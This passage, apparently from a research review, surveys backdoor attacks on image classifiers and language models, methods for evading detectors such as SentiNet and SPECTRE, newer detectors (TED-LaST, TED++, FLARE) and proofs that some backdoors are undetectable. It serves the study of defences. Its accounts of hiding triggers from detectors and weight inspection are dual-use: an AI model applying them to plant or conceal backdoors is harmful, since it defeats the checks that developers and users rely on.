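The total brightness equals the score, so a patch that raises the "automobile" score by 10 points must add 10 points of brightness somewhere, and in an ordinary network most of it will be near the patch. The network in this experiment had further layers after its feature maps, which weakens the link between brightness and score and may be why a few patches raised the score while staying hidden.

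An attacker who controls the weights can avoid this problem by choosing where the brightness appears, though it must still add up to the score. In a deep network, a cell in a late layer can depend on much of the picture, so training can make the cells over the bird's head respond to a patch in the corner. Noppel and colleagues' disguised backdoors had this effect, though they may not have worked in exactly this way.

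Chou and colleagues considered an attacker who controls training, but only against SentiNet's last step. Such an attacker could train the network to respond to the noise pattern that SentiNet pastes onto images as a control. They reply that the defender can choose the pattern after training, and they found that replacing random noise with a checkerboard hardly changed detection rates. They did not test an attacker who trains the network to darken the heatmap.

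SentiNet also has a weakness that an input-only attacker can exploit. When a patch was partly transparent and covered more than about 35% of the picture, SentiNet classified it as clean, and the attack still succeeded 90% of the time. A patch that large hides much of the original object, so SentiNet can't easily tell whether it has hijacked the prediction or merely covered up the evidence. Such a patch is conspicuous, which matters if a person is watching but may not if the camera is unattended. Chou and colleagues note that a big enough picture of a real toaster would also make the classifier output "toaster", and it is debatable whether that is an attack.

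A physical attacker usually has to avoid detection in more than one frame. In a video of a banana beside a printed patch, SentiNet caught the patch in 93.7% of frames and passed 90.2% of the frames without it. A majority vote over every ten frames was correct every time. Making SentiNet harder to evade also makes it slower. Most of its running time goes to an old image segmentation algorithm, which Chou and colleagues kept because attackers can control the output of the much faster neural networks that do the same job.

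### An adversary who controls some of the training data

An attacker who can only poison data cannot add a penalty to the loss, but Qi and colleagues got a similar effect from the data itself. Their attacker adds some triggered images with the target label and others with their true labels. The training set might then contain a bird with the trigger labelled "automobile" and another bird with the trigger labelled "bird". A network that relied on the trigger alone would misclassify the second bird, so it has to combine the trigger with other features of the picture.

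This removes the main reason Tran and colleagues gave for expecting a strong signature. Suppose the trigger pushes a picture towards "automobile" with strength t, and the bird's features push back with strength 4. With ordinary poisoning, the network can learn a large t, say 12, without penalty. With the correctly labelled images in the training set, a large t causes errors, so t might settle near 4. If the distance between the poisoned and clean groups is proportional to t, it falls to a third. The extra variance that the spectral signatures method relies on is proportional to the square of that distance, so it falls to a ninth.

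But a trigger with strength 4 would often fail. Qi and colleagues' attacker therefore trains the network on weakened versions of the trigger and uses the full version only in the attack. If the full trigger has twice the effect, its strength is 8, which easily outweighs the bird. The weakened versions also vary from image to image, which makes the poisoned samples less likely to form one tight cluster.

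Qi and colleagues tested two versions of the attack on CIFAR-10 and compared them with six existing attacks. Adaptive-Blend uses a faint pattern across the picture, and Adaptive-Patch uses small patches. Every attack used 150 images with the target label, and the table shows the share of these images that each detector removed.

| Detector | Six existing attacks | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
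|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 53.8–98.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4–100% | 6.9% | 0% |

The SPECTRE row is the most informative, since the other detectors already missed much of the poison in some of the existing attacks. After SPECTRE filtered the data and the defender retrained, the existing attacks succeeded at most 7.7% of the time, while Adaptive-Blend succeeded 69.0% of the time and Adaptive-Patch 94.8%. The comparison favoured the defender, because Qi and colleagues ran each detector on networks trained with and without random changes to the images, such as flips and crops, and reported whichever result was better for the defence.

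The adaptive attacks used more altered images in total, because the correctly labelled ones were added to the 150, but this doesn't explain the result. When Qi and colleagues gave the existing attacks 300 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed at least 98.7% of them. They also ran the patch attack with the same triggers but without the correctly labelled images, and SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poisoned images.

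The results on other data are harder to interpret. On a ten-class set of larger photographs, SPECTRE removed all the poison from two ordinary attacks and none from the adaptive ones, which matches the CIFAR-10 results. On German traffic signs it again removed nothing from the adaptive attacks, but it also removed nothing from three of the four ordinary ones, so its failure there is weak evidence that the adaptation worked. Spectral signatures did better than on CIFAR-10, removing 74.4% of the Adaptive-Patch samples, but it also discarded a quarter of the clean data.

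A data-only attacker may also be able to mislead saliency maps. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) examines backdoors that send each class to a different label, so that a triggered bird becomes a cat and a triggered cat becomes a deer. The network therefore has to recognise the animal as well as the trigger. In the paper's examples, Grad-CAM highlighted a small region around the trigger when the backdoor had a single target class. When the target depended on the class, it highlighted other parts of the picture, over an area about as large as for a clean image. The paper doesn't test SentiNet on these attacks, but the examples suggest that SentiNet's heatmap would often miss the trigger. In exchange, the attacker can no longer send every triggered picture to the same label.

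### What hiding in the data costs

Evading detection weakened some attacks much more than others. On CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Blend succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary version. Adaptive-Patch succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 100% for the same triggers without the correctly labelled images. On the larger photographs, Adaptive-Blend succeeded 60.8% of the time, compared with 93.1% for the ordinary version. Accuracy on clean images never fell by more than about half a percentage point, so a user who validates the model would be unlikely to notice.

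Qi and colleagues measured the trade-off between evading detection and attack success by varying the number of correctly labelled triggered images in Adaptive-Blend. With none, the attack succeeded 89.0% of the time, but SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poison. With the largest number they tried, SPECTRE removed nothing, but the attack succeeded only 56.5% of the time. An attacker therefore has to guess how good the defender's detector is and add just enough of these images to evade it, since any more would weaken the backdoor for no benefit.

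The attack also has to stay small. Both versions became much easier to detect when the number of images with the target label rose to 1,000, because with that many examples the trigger becomes a strong statistical pattern again, despite the images that contradict it. But a low number isn't enough to avoid detection. SPECTRE still removed 84% of the poison from the ordinary blended attack with only 50 poisoned images.

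Even the successful attacks left some trace. Qi and colleagues used the true labels to fit the linear boundary that best separates poisoned from clean representations. The two groups were much closer than in ordinary attacks, but they still differed. A defender couldn't use this as a detector, because fitting the boundary requires already knowing which samples are poisoned. The remaining difference does mean that the attacker, who controlled only the data, had not achieved the complete match that Tan and Shokri's penalty aims for. Qi and colleagues leave open whether poisoning alone could achieve that.

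Evading one kind of detector doesn't hide the backdoor from others. *Neural Cleanse*, the 2019 method by Wang and colleagues that reconstructs a likely trigger, reduced Adaptive-Patch's success rate to 2.2%, though it left Adaptive-Blend's at 72.4%. STRIP, the output-based detector, caught only 21.3% of Adaptive-Patch's poisoned training images but 99.9% of its triggered test images. The weakened triggers hid the poisoned images during training, but the full trigger used at test time was as easy to detect as any other.

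The attacker can use a weaker trigger at test time too, and Qi and colleagues measured what that costs against STRIP.

| Trigger at test time | Attack success | Caught by STRIP |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| Second | 86.5% | 70.0% |
| Third | 59.7% | 35.0% |
| Weakest | 25.6% | 5.3% |

If the chance of being caught didn't depend on whether the trigger worked, the third option would be best for the attacker, fooling the model and passing the filter about 39% of the time (0.597 × 0.65). The true figure is probably lower, because a trigger that works is more likely to be detected. STRIP wrongly flagged 10% of clean inputs in these tests, which is more than most defenders would accept.

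### Following an input through the layers

The four detectors that Qi and colleagues defeated use representations from a single late layer. By that layer, the network already represents a bird image containing the trigger as an automobile. A detector that also uses earlier layers might find one where the image's representation still resembles that of a bird.

Topological Evolution Dynamics, or TED, is a 2024 method based on this idea. At each layer, it sorts a set of trusted samples by their distance from the new input and records the position, or rank, of the first one in the predicted class. If the model predicts "automobile" and the nearest trusted samples at some layer are a bird, a frog and an automobile, in that order, the rank at that layer is 3. Over five layers, a genuine automobile might have ranks of 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and a bird image with the trigger might have ranks of 3, 6,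 9, 4 and 1. Both end at rank 1, but the bird's ranks rise before they fall. TED learns the usual pattern of ranks from clean samples and flags inputs that don't fit it.

*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why TED struggled against Qi and colleagues' attacks. First, TED fits one model of normal behaviour to all the classes together, so a bird image with the trigger can go undetected if its ranks would be normal for a frog or a ship. Second, TED treats every layer alike, although in some layers the ranks vary so much even for clean images that they carry little information.

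TED-LaST therefore fits a separate model to each class and gives more weight to informative layers. To choose the weights, it links every trusted sample at a layer to its nearest neighbours and measures how much more often the links join members of the same class than chance predicts, a quantity called modularity. A layer in which automobiles mostly link to other automobiles gets a weight near 1, and one in which they link to samples of any class gets a weight near 0. The method multiplies each rank by its layer's weight before looking for anomalies.

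The size of the difference in routes can be expressed as the sum of the changes in rank from layer to layer,

CTD = Σₗ |Kₗ₊₁ − Kₗ|,

where Kₗ is the rank at layer l. For the invented ranks above, this is 2 for the automobile and 14 for the bird. Mo and colleagues found that triggered inputs tended to have higher values than clean inputs of the target class in all the attacks they plotted, including Qi and colleagues' two.

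On CIFAR-10, TED-LaST had F1 scores of 93.7% against Adaptive-Blend and 92.9% against Adaptive-Patch, compared with 69.4% and 79.3% for TED. The F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), combines precision (P), the share of alarms that are correct, with recall (R), the share of triggered inputs that are caught. These scores and the reported precision imply that TED-LaST caught about 93% and 91% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 5 to 6% of clean ones. Half of the test inputs contained a trigger, so precision was much higher than it would be in practice. If one input in a thousand were triggered, only about 1.5% of the alarms would be correct.

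*TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies a different weakness in TED, whose ranks ignore how far away the neighbours are. If the defender has only five trusted samples per class, a triggered input can be far from all of them, yet the nearest may still be an automobile, so TED records a perfect rank of 1. TED++ estimates how widely clean samples of a class normally spread at each layer and calls the space within that distance a tube. If the nearest trusted automobile is further away than the tube's radius, the input gets the worst possible rank for that layer.

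The table shows the AUROC of both methods on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of trusted samples per class.

| Trusted samples per class | Adaptive-Blend, TED → TED++ | Adaptive-Patch, TED → TED++ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.760 → 0.998 | 0.836 → 0.993 |
| 5 | 0.623 → 0.931 | 0.864 → 0.996 |
| 2 | 0.680 → 0.962 | 0.455 → 0.936 |

These are strong results with very little trusted data, such as the 200 samples per class that TED-LaST used. But TED++ depends on having samples from every class. When 40% of the classes were missing from the trusted set, its AUROC against Adaptive-Blend fell from 0.931 to 0.811.

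Le, Zhang and colleagues conclude that Qi and colleagues were partly wrong about latent separation, because triggered and clean inputs were clearly separate in most layers. The two findings conflict less than this suggests, because the detectors worked under different conditions. Qi and colleagues' detectors searched the training set, where the triggers were weak, and used one late layer without knowing which samples to trust. TED++ and TED-LaST check inputs at use, when the attacker needs the full trigger, and compare them with trusted samples across many layers. STRIP's much better results on test images than on training images suggest that it matters which of the two a detector checks. Detecting triggered inputs to a finished model is also less useful to a developer who wanted to keep the backdoor out.

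### Finding hidden poison in the training set

FLARE, by Hou and colleagues, is a fairer answer to Qi and colleagues because it searches the training set. Like TED++, it uses many layers, but it needs no trusted data. For each training image, it finds the most unusual activation in every feature map, relative to that map's normal range, and combines these values into one list. A trigger with slight effects in many layers can then stand out overall.

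FLARE clusters the images from all classes together and has to avoid mistaking a class for the poison. Late layers separate birds from ships very clearly, so it drops them one at a time until most of the images form a single stable group. It then splits the data in two and labels the more stable cluster as poison. Stability here is the range of densities over which a cluster stays in one piece,

κ = λ_end − λ_start,

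where the density level λ is 1 divided by the distance within which points count as neighbours. A cluster that first appears at a distance of 0.5 and breaks up at 0.1 has a stability of 10 − 2 = 8. One that appears at 0.5 and breaks up at 0.25 has a stability of 4 − 2 = 2. Hou and colleagues expect poisoned images to hold together longer because they share a trigger, while clean images vary in many ways.

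FLARE found at least 94% of the poisoned images in 21 of 22 attacks on CIFAR-10 that were not designed to reduce latent separation, and 80.5% in the other. It almost never flagged a clean image. Against Adaptive-Patch, it found 92.1% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1.05% of clean ones. Hou and colleagues present this as robustness in the worst case.

Hou and colleagues probably didn't test FLARE against the hardest version of Adaptive-Blend, because they poisoned 10% of the training set. On CIFAR-10 that is about 5,000 images, and Qi and colleagues' attacks had already become easy to detect at 1,000. Hou and colleagues tested lower poisoning rates, down to 2%, only with ordinary attacks, not with Adaptive-Blend. FLARE may also miss too many poisoned images to stop the backdoor. If it misses 7.9% of 5,000, about 395 remain, and Qi and colleagues needed only 150 to plant a backdoor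 that worked 97.5% of the time. Hou and colleagues report attack success after retraining for the other 22 attacks but not for Adaptive-Blend.

### Defences tested by the people who built them

None of these three replies was tested against an attack designed specifically to defeat it. Qi and colleagues built their attacks to defeat detectors that look for two clusters in a late layer, so those attacks are not necessarily adaptive towards a detector that tracks ranks across layers.

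Mo and colleagues went furthest in trying to make the test harder. They combined three known ways of hiding a backdoor: correctly labelled triggered images, partial triggers during training, and a single trigger that leads to different classes depending on the picture. Against the most complex combination on CIFAR-10, TED-LaST scored an F1 of 87.9%, compared with 76.4% for TED. TED-LaST's lowest score against any combination was 85.6%. Combining the methods also made the backdoor less reliable and the model less accurate. The most complex attack succeeded 84.1% of the time, compared with 99.8% for a plain backdoor, and accuracy on clean images was 78.8% instead of 86.4%.

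However, the attacks combined tricks developed earlier against other detectors. An attacker who knew TED-LaST in detail could look for attacks that change the ranks mainly in layers with low weights. This would be difficult for a data-only attacker, who has no direct control over any layer. An attacker who runs the training could penalise unusual ranks directly or use a smooth substitute for them. It might be impossible to make the whole route look normal, because the representation of the bird must change into that of an "automobile" somewhere in the network. But the attacker may only need to move that change to layers where clean inputs also behave erratically, though nobody has tested this.

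Le, Zhang and colleagues tested TED++ against nine existing attacks, including four in which they class the adversary as controlling the training process. It did well against all nine on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of at least 0.917. These results suggest that TED++ works against a range of attacks, but they are weak evidence that it would catch an adversary who knows the detector, because none of the attacks was designed to evade it.

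Many papers on backdoor defences do not consider an adaptive attacker. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on these defences, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker. The share was 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences, perhaps because security reviewers are more likely to ask for it. These figures contradict the claim in the review's introduction that researchers almost never test defences against attackers who know them. However, the review counted only whether a paper considered such an attacker, not how strong the attack was.

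The tests also used a narrow range of datasets. More than 73% of the defences were evaluated on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, while only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Only nine of the 183 papers measured how stealthy the attacks were. A defence can therefore do well against many attacks that are all easy to detect in the same way.

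Abad and colleagues then ran 15 defences themselves, using five attacks, four kinds of network and three datasets. The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time. On ImageNet-1K, only Meta-Sift kept attack success near zero without ruining the model. The other defences either left the backdoor working, reduced clean accuracy to almost nothing or failed to finish. When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, attack success rates varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a single good result may partly reflect luck.

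Abad and colleagues included spectral signatures in their tests. On CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate after filtering was 41.4% when 0.5% of the data was poisoned and 95.3% when 20% was. These results are much worse for the defence than those Tran and colleagues originally reported, although none of the five attacks was adapted to it. Some of the difference may come from the settings, because Abad and colleagues used the defaults in each defence's published code and acknowledge that this probably made several methods look worse than they could be. But a real defender who doesn't know the attack would have little to guide tuning.

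The re-evaluation didn't test SentiNet, SPECTRE, TED-LaST, TED++ or FLARE, and it didn't use Qi and colleagues' attacks. It gives a reason to doubt results from small datasets in general, but no direct evidence about whether the newer detectors still work against an attacker who knows about them.

### Results by type of adversary

| What the adversary controls | Detector | Result | Cost to the adversary, or limit of the test |
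|---|---|---|---|
| A small patch in the input | SentiNet | Patches fooled the model and stayed hidden about 10% of the time | Most of the attack's success |
| A large, partly transparent patch | SentiNet | Evaded detection with 90% success | Covers over a third of the picture |
| Some training data | Spectral signatures, activation clustering, SCAn, SPECTRE | Removed at most 13.3% of the poison on CIFAR-10 | Lower success in some cases; only a few hundred altered images |
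| Some training data | TED-LaST | Caught about 91–93% of triggered inputs | Attack aimed at other detectors |
| Some training data | TED++ | AUROC of 0.931–0.996 with five trusted samples per class | Attack aimed at other detectors |
| Some training data | FLARE | Found 92.1% of Adaptive-Patch samples | Tested only with 10% of the data poisoned |
| The training process | Spectral signatures, activation clustering | Backdoor worked 74–97% of the time after filtering | Extra training; hidden only in the attacker's own network |
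| The training process | SentiNet | Little better than chance | At most about one percentage point of clean accuracy |
| The training process | Functional attribution | No adaptive test | Unknown |

The evidence is clearest for attackers with the least and the most control. An attacker limited to a small patch gives up a lot to hide from SentiNet, while one who controls the training gives up very little to hide. Attackers who control only the training data can evade methods that use a single late layer, often without giving up much. They can also get many triggered inputs past TED, even though it tracks inputs through many layers. Nobody has yet shown that they can evade TED-LaST, TED++ or FLARE.

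Two experiments would do the most to settle this. The first is to run FLARE against both of Qi and colleagues' attacks with about 150 poisoned images, then retrain and measure whether the backdoor still works. If it doesn't, the attacks evaded detection because the detectors examined a poorly chosen layer, not because the poison left no trace. The second is to let an attacker who controls only the data design the poison with access to TED-LaST, TED++ and FLARE, and to report attack success and detection together as the trigger gets weaker, as Qi and colleagues did for STRIP. If every trigger that works reliably is also easy to detect, developers who train their own models have an advantage over the attacker. But if some triggers work and escape detection, controlling the training process helps the attacker but isn't necessary.

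## Whether theory guarantees detection or evasion

An experiment can show that one attack evades one detector, but not that every backdoor is detectable or that some backdoor can evade every detector. A proof can settle such questions, but only for networks that meet its assumptions. The answers also depend on whether the defender examines a training set, a finished model or a single input.

### Poison can look like an ordinary feature

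Most detectors that search a training set treat poisoned samples as outliers. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that this can't work in general, because a trigger may be indistinguishable from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, left the labels unchanged and trained a classifier. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the prediction towards "cat". An attacker may not need to alter the data at all. Adding a tennis ball to an image can make a classifier trained on the original ImageNet pictures label it "tennis ball".

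Every detector therefore needs an assumption about the clean data or the attack. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume latent separation, which Qi and colleagues' attack largely removes. Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the average margin by which a network favours the given label on samples with a certain feature, after training on exactly k other samples that have it. The feature's strength is

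s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

One more picture of a rare dog breed helps a network with that breed far more than one more picture containing grass helps it with grass. If p samples contain the trigger and each network trains on a fraction α of the data, the formal assumption is that the trigger's strength at k = αp exceeds that of any other feature found in p samples by at least some δ.

Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature is sensible because it follows from the attacker's goal. A backdoor must raise the margin on triggered samples from a low value at k = 0 to a high one at k = p, so its strength must be high somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have good reason to flag it instead.

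Data attribution can then find the poison. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 for each experiment and estimated how much including one training sample changes the output on another. Poisoned samples should have a large influence on one another, since each teaches the network to respond to the trigger. The defender looks for the group of p samples whose members influence the group most, compared with samples outside it. If n is the size of the training set and η bounds the mean squared error of the influence estimates, this group is exactly the poison whenever

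δ > 2pCη^½n^¼,

where C is a constant that the proof leaves unspecified.

Finding the best group exactly would take too long, so the researchers used an approximate search. Across eight experiments, its scores separated poisoned from clean samples with an AUROC between 0.744 and 0.955. After the researchers removed the highest-scoring samples and retrained, the networks classified 83 to 85% of triggered images correctly, compared with 11 to 76% without a defence. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

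In one experiment with 5% of the images poisoned, the assumption failed at first. The networks trained on half of the data, which already contained so much poison that adding more made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was therefore close to zero, and the AUROC of that measure was only 0.609. It rose to 0.993 when the networks trained on 30% of the data instead. An attacker who knew the method could try to cause this failure by adding more poison, and a defender who didn't know how much poison there was would have to guess what fraction of the data to train on. The experiments used standard attacks that were not designed to exploit this.

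### A trigger that works like a digital signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) covers the risk to a user who buys a finished model. Its hypothetical example is a firm that trains a loan classifier for a bank, then secretly sells applicants small changes to their details that guarantee approval.

The first construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The attacker adds a signature checker to the classifier and treats each input as a message plus a possible signature. In a loan application, the signature could occupy the last few digits of the numbers. Ordinary applications almost never contain a valid signature, so the checker leaves the output unchanged. When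 the attacker replaces those digits with a valid signature, the checker changes the output. Each application needs its own signature, so seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make another.

This works for any classifier if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography relies on that assumption. A defender who can only query the model then can't find, in polynomial time, a single input on which it differs from the original. Polynomial time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

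The theorem rules out efficient detectors that rely only on queries, but attribution-based detectors also use the model's internals. The construction isn't designed to hide the checker from a defender who reads the weights, so that defender could discover the backdoor but still couldn't produce an input that triggers it.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that backdoors can be undetectable to a defender who sees the weights, but only for two types of network. Both have one hidden layer of fixed random weights, and only the output layer is trained. The first type uses cosine functions, and the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The second uses ReLU neurons, which output a weighted sum of their inputs, or zero if the sum is negative. In both cases, the attacker trains honestly on the correct data and tampers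 only with the random numbers.

The ReLU construction shows why spectral tests fail. An honest trainer draws each neuron's weights from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 in every direction. The attacker uses the covariance

I + θννᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and ν is a secret direction with few non-zero entries. This raises the variance along ν to 1 + θ, much as poison adds variance to a class in Tran and colleagues' lemma. But the increase is small enough for chance variation in other directions to hide it. The defender could test every possible sparse direction, but with 1,000 inputs and 30 non-zero entries there are about 2 × 10⁵⁷ sets of positions to try. The proof assumes that no efficient method can detect such a direction, a problem known as sparse PCA. A spectral test that reliably detected the backdoor would solve that problem.

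These results have three limits. First, the proofs don't cover networks that learn their hidden layers by gradient descent, as nearly all modern networks do. Second, a backdoor can be undetectable without giving its owner any special power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that someone without the key to the cosine construction can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key provides. Third, the theorems for visible weights concern a defender who has the model but no triggered input. In those constructions, the attacker adds the same secret vector to every input, so anyone who sees one triggered input and its original can recover the vector by subtraction. The theorems therefore don't rule out detectors that check inputs as they arrive, such as SentiNet or functional attribution.

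### Proofs for deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues extend earlier results by showing that backdoors in networks of any depth can be undetectable, even to a defender who sees the weights and has unlimited computing power. The result requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that maps the input to fewer numbers. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, and the remaining layers must not magnify or shrink differences between their inputs too much.

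The attacker chooses a secret vector z of +1s and −1s, then draws each row of the matrix so that its product with z is almost zero. For example, if z is (1, 1, −1, 1), a row might be (0.9, −0.4, 1.2, 0.7), because 0.9 − 0.4 − 1.2 + 0.7 = 0. Adding z to any input then barely changes the first layer's output, so it barely changes the final output. An ordinary random matrix also has such vectors, because some of the 2ⁿ combinations of signs nearly cancel by chance. The attacker has the advantage of knowing one, because finding one from the matrix alone is infeasible under standard assumptions about lattices.

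The probability that a test raises an alarm can differ between honest and backdoored networks by about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, because their distributions are not identical. If n is 100 times m, this difference is 0.1, so a test that flags 5% of honest networks could flag about 15% of backdoored ones. The attacker's advantage over other people in finding such pairs of inputs grows roughly as 2^(n/m).

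This backdoor lets the attacker change an input substantially while the output stays almost the same, which could help someone hide a difference that the network should have detected. Unlike most backdoors, it doesn't let the attacker choose a label. The theorem is therefore strong evidence that a trainer can keep a secret in the weights, but it doesn't show that they can hide a rule that makes the network classify birds as automobiles.

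Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, prove that for ordinary backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers, including deep ones, distinguishing the backdoored model from a clean reference is at least as hard as sparse PCA. The reference, however, is a copy of the original classifier with random noise added to some of its weights. If the original's top label wins by a large enough margin, the copy gives the same label as the original on every input. They argue that any sound detector must therefore accept the copy as clean.

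Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that training doesn't naturally produce the weights in this reference. This is a serious practical weakness, because the theorem doesn't show that the noise in those weights is hard to detect. A defender could reject every model that contained such noise, and would seldom reject an honest one if few honest developers added it.

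Eggen and colleagues build backdoors into normally trained networks using directions in the representations that already separate one class from another. They reduce detection to distinguishing two unknown distributions of weights, and they conjecture, but do not prove, that this is infeasible. Their backdoors survived five defences, but these did not include saliency maps, influence functions or spectral signatures. So the case for undetectability in normally trained networks still rests on experiments against particular defences.

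### A game between attacker and defender

A defender who has a suspicious input as well as the model may be more likely to detect a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this case as a game.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class of functions that output 0 or 1.
2. Chance selects a trigger x* from that distribution.
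3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which.

The trigger in this game is a whole input rather than a patch, and it is selected at random. The randomness matters because an attacker who chose the trigger could start with a function that already behaved oddly at x* and remove the oddity, and the defender could not tell which function was the original. Real attackers choose their triggers, so the guarantees apply most naturally to methods that would work for almost any trigger.

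With unlimited computation, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. If d is this dimension, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides constant factors. The defender can therefore win almost every time if the backdoor affects far fewer than one in d inputs.

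The winning strategy is to relearn the function from small samples. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the label of the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the suspect function. Suppose d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. A sample of 200,000 inputs has at least an 80% chance of containing no backdoored ones, and enough repetitions reduce the defender's chance of losing to about 1.5%. For large neural networks, d is so large that the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers.

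The general strategy takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defender can win if ε is small enough and an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples. In a model of computation where programs can query a shared random function, they also construct a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

But an efficient defender can't always win. Polynomial-size circuits are networks of logic gates whose number grows no faster than a power of the input's length, and they can carry out any efficient computation. Christiano and colleagues prove that this class is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions exist and indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Such obfuscation rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that behave identically. The attacker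 starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, then flips the output at the trigger x*. The defender can't predict the original output, and obfuscation hides the special treatment of x*. No efficient detector therefore does noticeably better than guessing, whether it uses activations, saliency maps or influence functions. However, ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit.

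### When the internal route gives the trigger away

Inspecting how a model computes an answer can sometimes guarantee detection, as with decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and outputs the label at the leaf the input reaches. Christiano and colleagues prove that when all inputs are equally likely, a defender can detect the trigger in a tree of polynomial size by checking the depth of the leaf it reaches.

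A leaf at depth 20 receives about one in a million random inputs, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 0.1% of inputs reach depth 20 or more. Suppose the backdoor changes the label of x*, which reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and one at depth b in the backdoored tree. The trees then disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves, which is at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs. If the backdoor may affect at most 2⁻⁴⁰ of inputs, a + b must be at least 40, so at least one of the two leaves must be at depth 20 or more. The leaf in the backdoored tree is almost certainly that deep, because a random x* rarely reaches such a leaf in the original.

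Researchers would like this kind of guarantee for mechanistic anomaly detection, but it doesn't extend easily to other models. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula, found by Thomas Read, with a backdoor that changes the output on only one input, yet each gate receives every possible combination of signals on at least an eighth of random inputs. A detector that checked gates one at a time for rare combinations would find nothing. But rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is active on only one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ inputs, where n is the number of input bits.

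A backdoor therefore doesn't have to make any single component behave unusually. Detectors that combine evidence from the whole model, as functional attribution does, might still catch it. But Keenan and colleagues' argument from flat directions in parameter space doesn't provide a guarantee like the one for trees.

### What an attacker can plant through labels

Attackers who can only poison data have much less freedom to use cryptography. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if information about the trigger rule enters training only through the labels, these attackers can't plant a rule that is too hard for a defender to reconstruct. The victim's network has to learn the rule from labelled examples, so the attack fails if the rule is too hard to learn. Otherwise, a defender with equally many labelled examples from the same distribution can learn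 it by running the same training procedure.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the secret was which position in the list mattered, the attacker's models recognised the rule with 86 to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85 to 93%. When the secret was a set of 16 random multipliers, both groups' accuracy was between 48 and 51%. The attacker's models had partly memorised their training examples but hadn't learned a rule that worked on new ones.

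This result helps defenders, but it concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. Getting thousands of labelled trigger examples is already much of the difficulty. Defenders can try to generate them by searching for inputs that produce the harmful output. In Kaneko's tests, this worked as well as having the true labels when the trigger required one or two particular strings. When it required ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples.

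The proof also requires the training inputs to come from the distribution on which the attacker will use the backdoor. Qi and colleagues' attack doesn't meet this condition, because it trains on weakened triggers and uses the full trigger later. Kaneko's theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a data-only attacker can evade detectors that measure representations.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

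Even if detection is impossible, a defender may be able to make a backdoor harmless. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their approach comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 10 but is wrong on some inputs. To find 3 + 4, the user picks a random number, say 5, and has the program compute 3 + 5 and 4 − 5. It returns 8 and 9, then adds them to get 7. An attacker who had corrupted only the answer to 3 + 4 would not change this result. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer guards against occasional errors.

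In the 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to models with good average accuracy, which the defender can check on a random sample. They assume nothing else about the suspect model, but the true labels must have a simple structure. One theorem covers labels close to a linear function, with inputs spread evenly over a bounded convex region. To label a suspicious input, the defender queries the model at two random points on a line through that input and extrapolates linearly from the two answers. The defender repeats this and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of input features, whereas the number of samples needed to learn the function from scratch grows at least in proportion to it.

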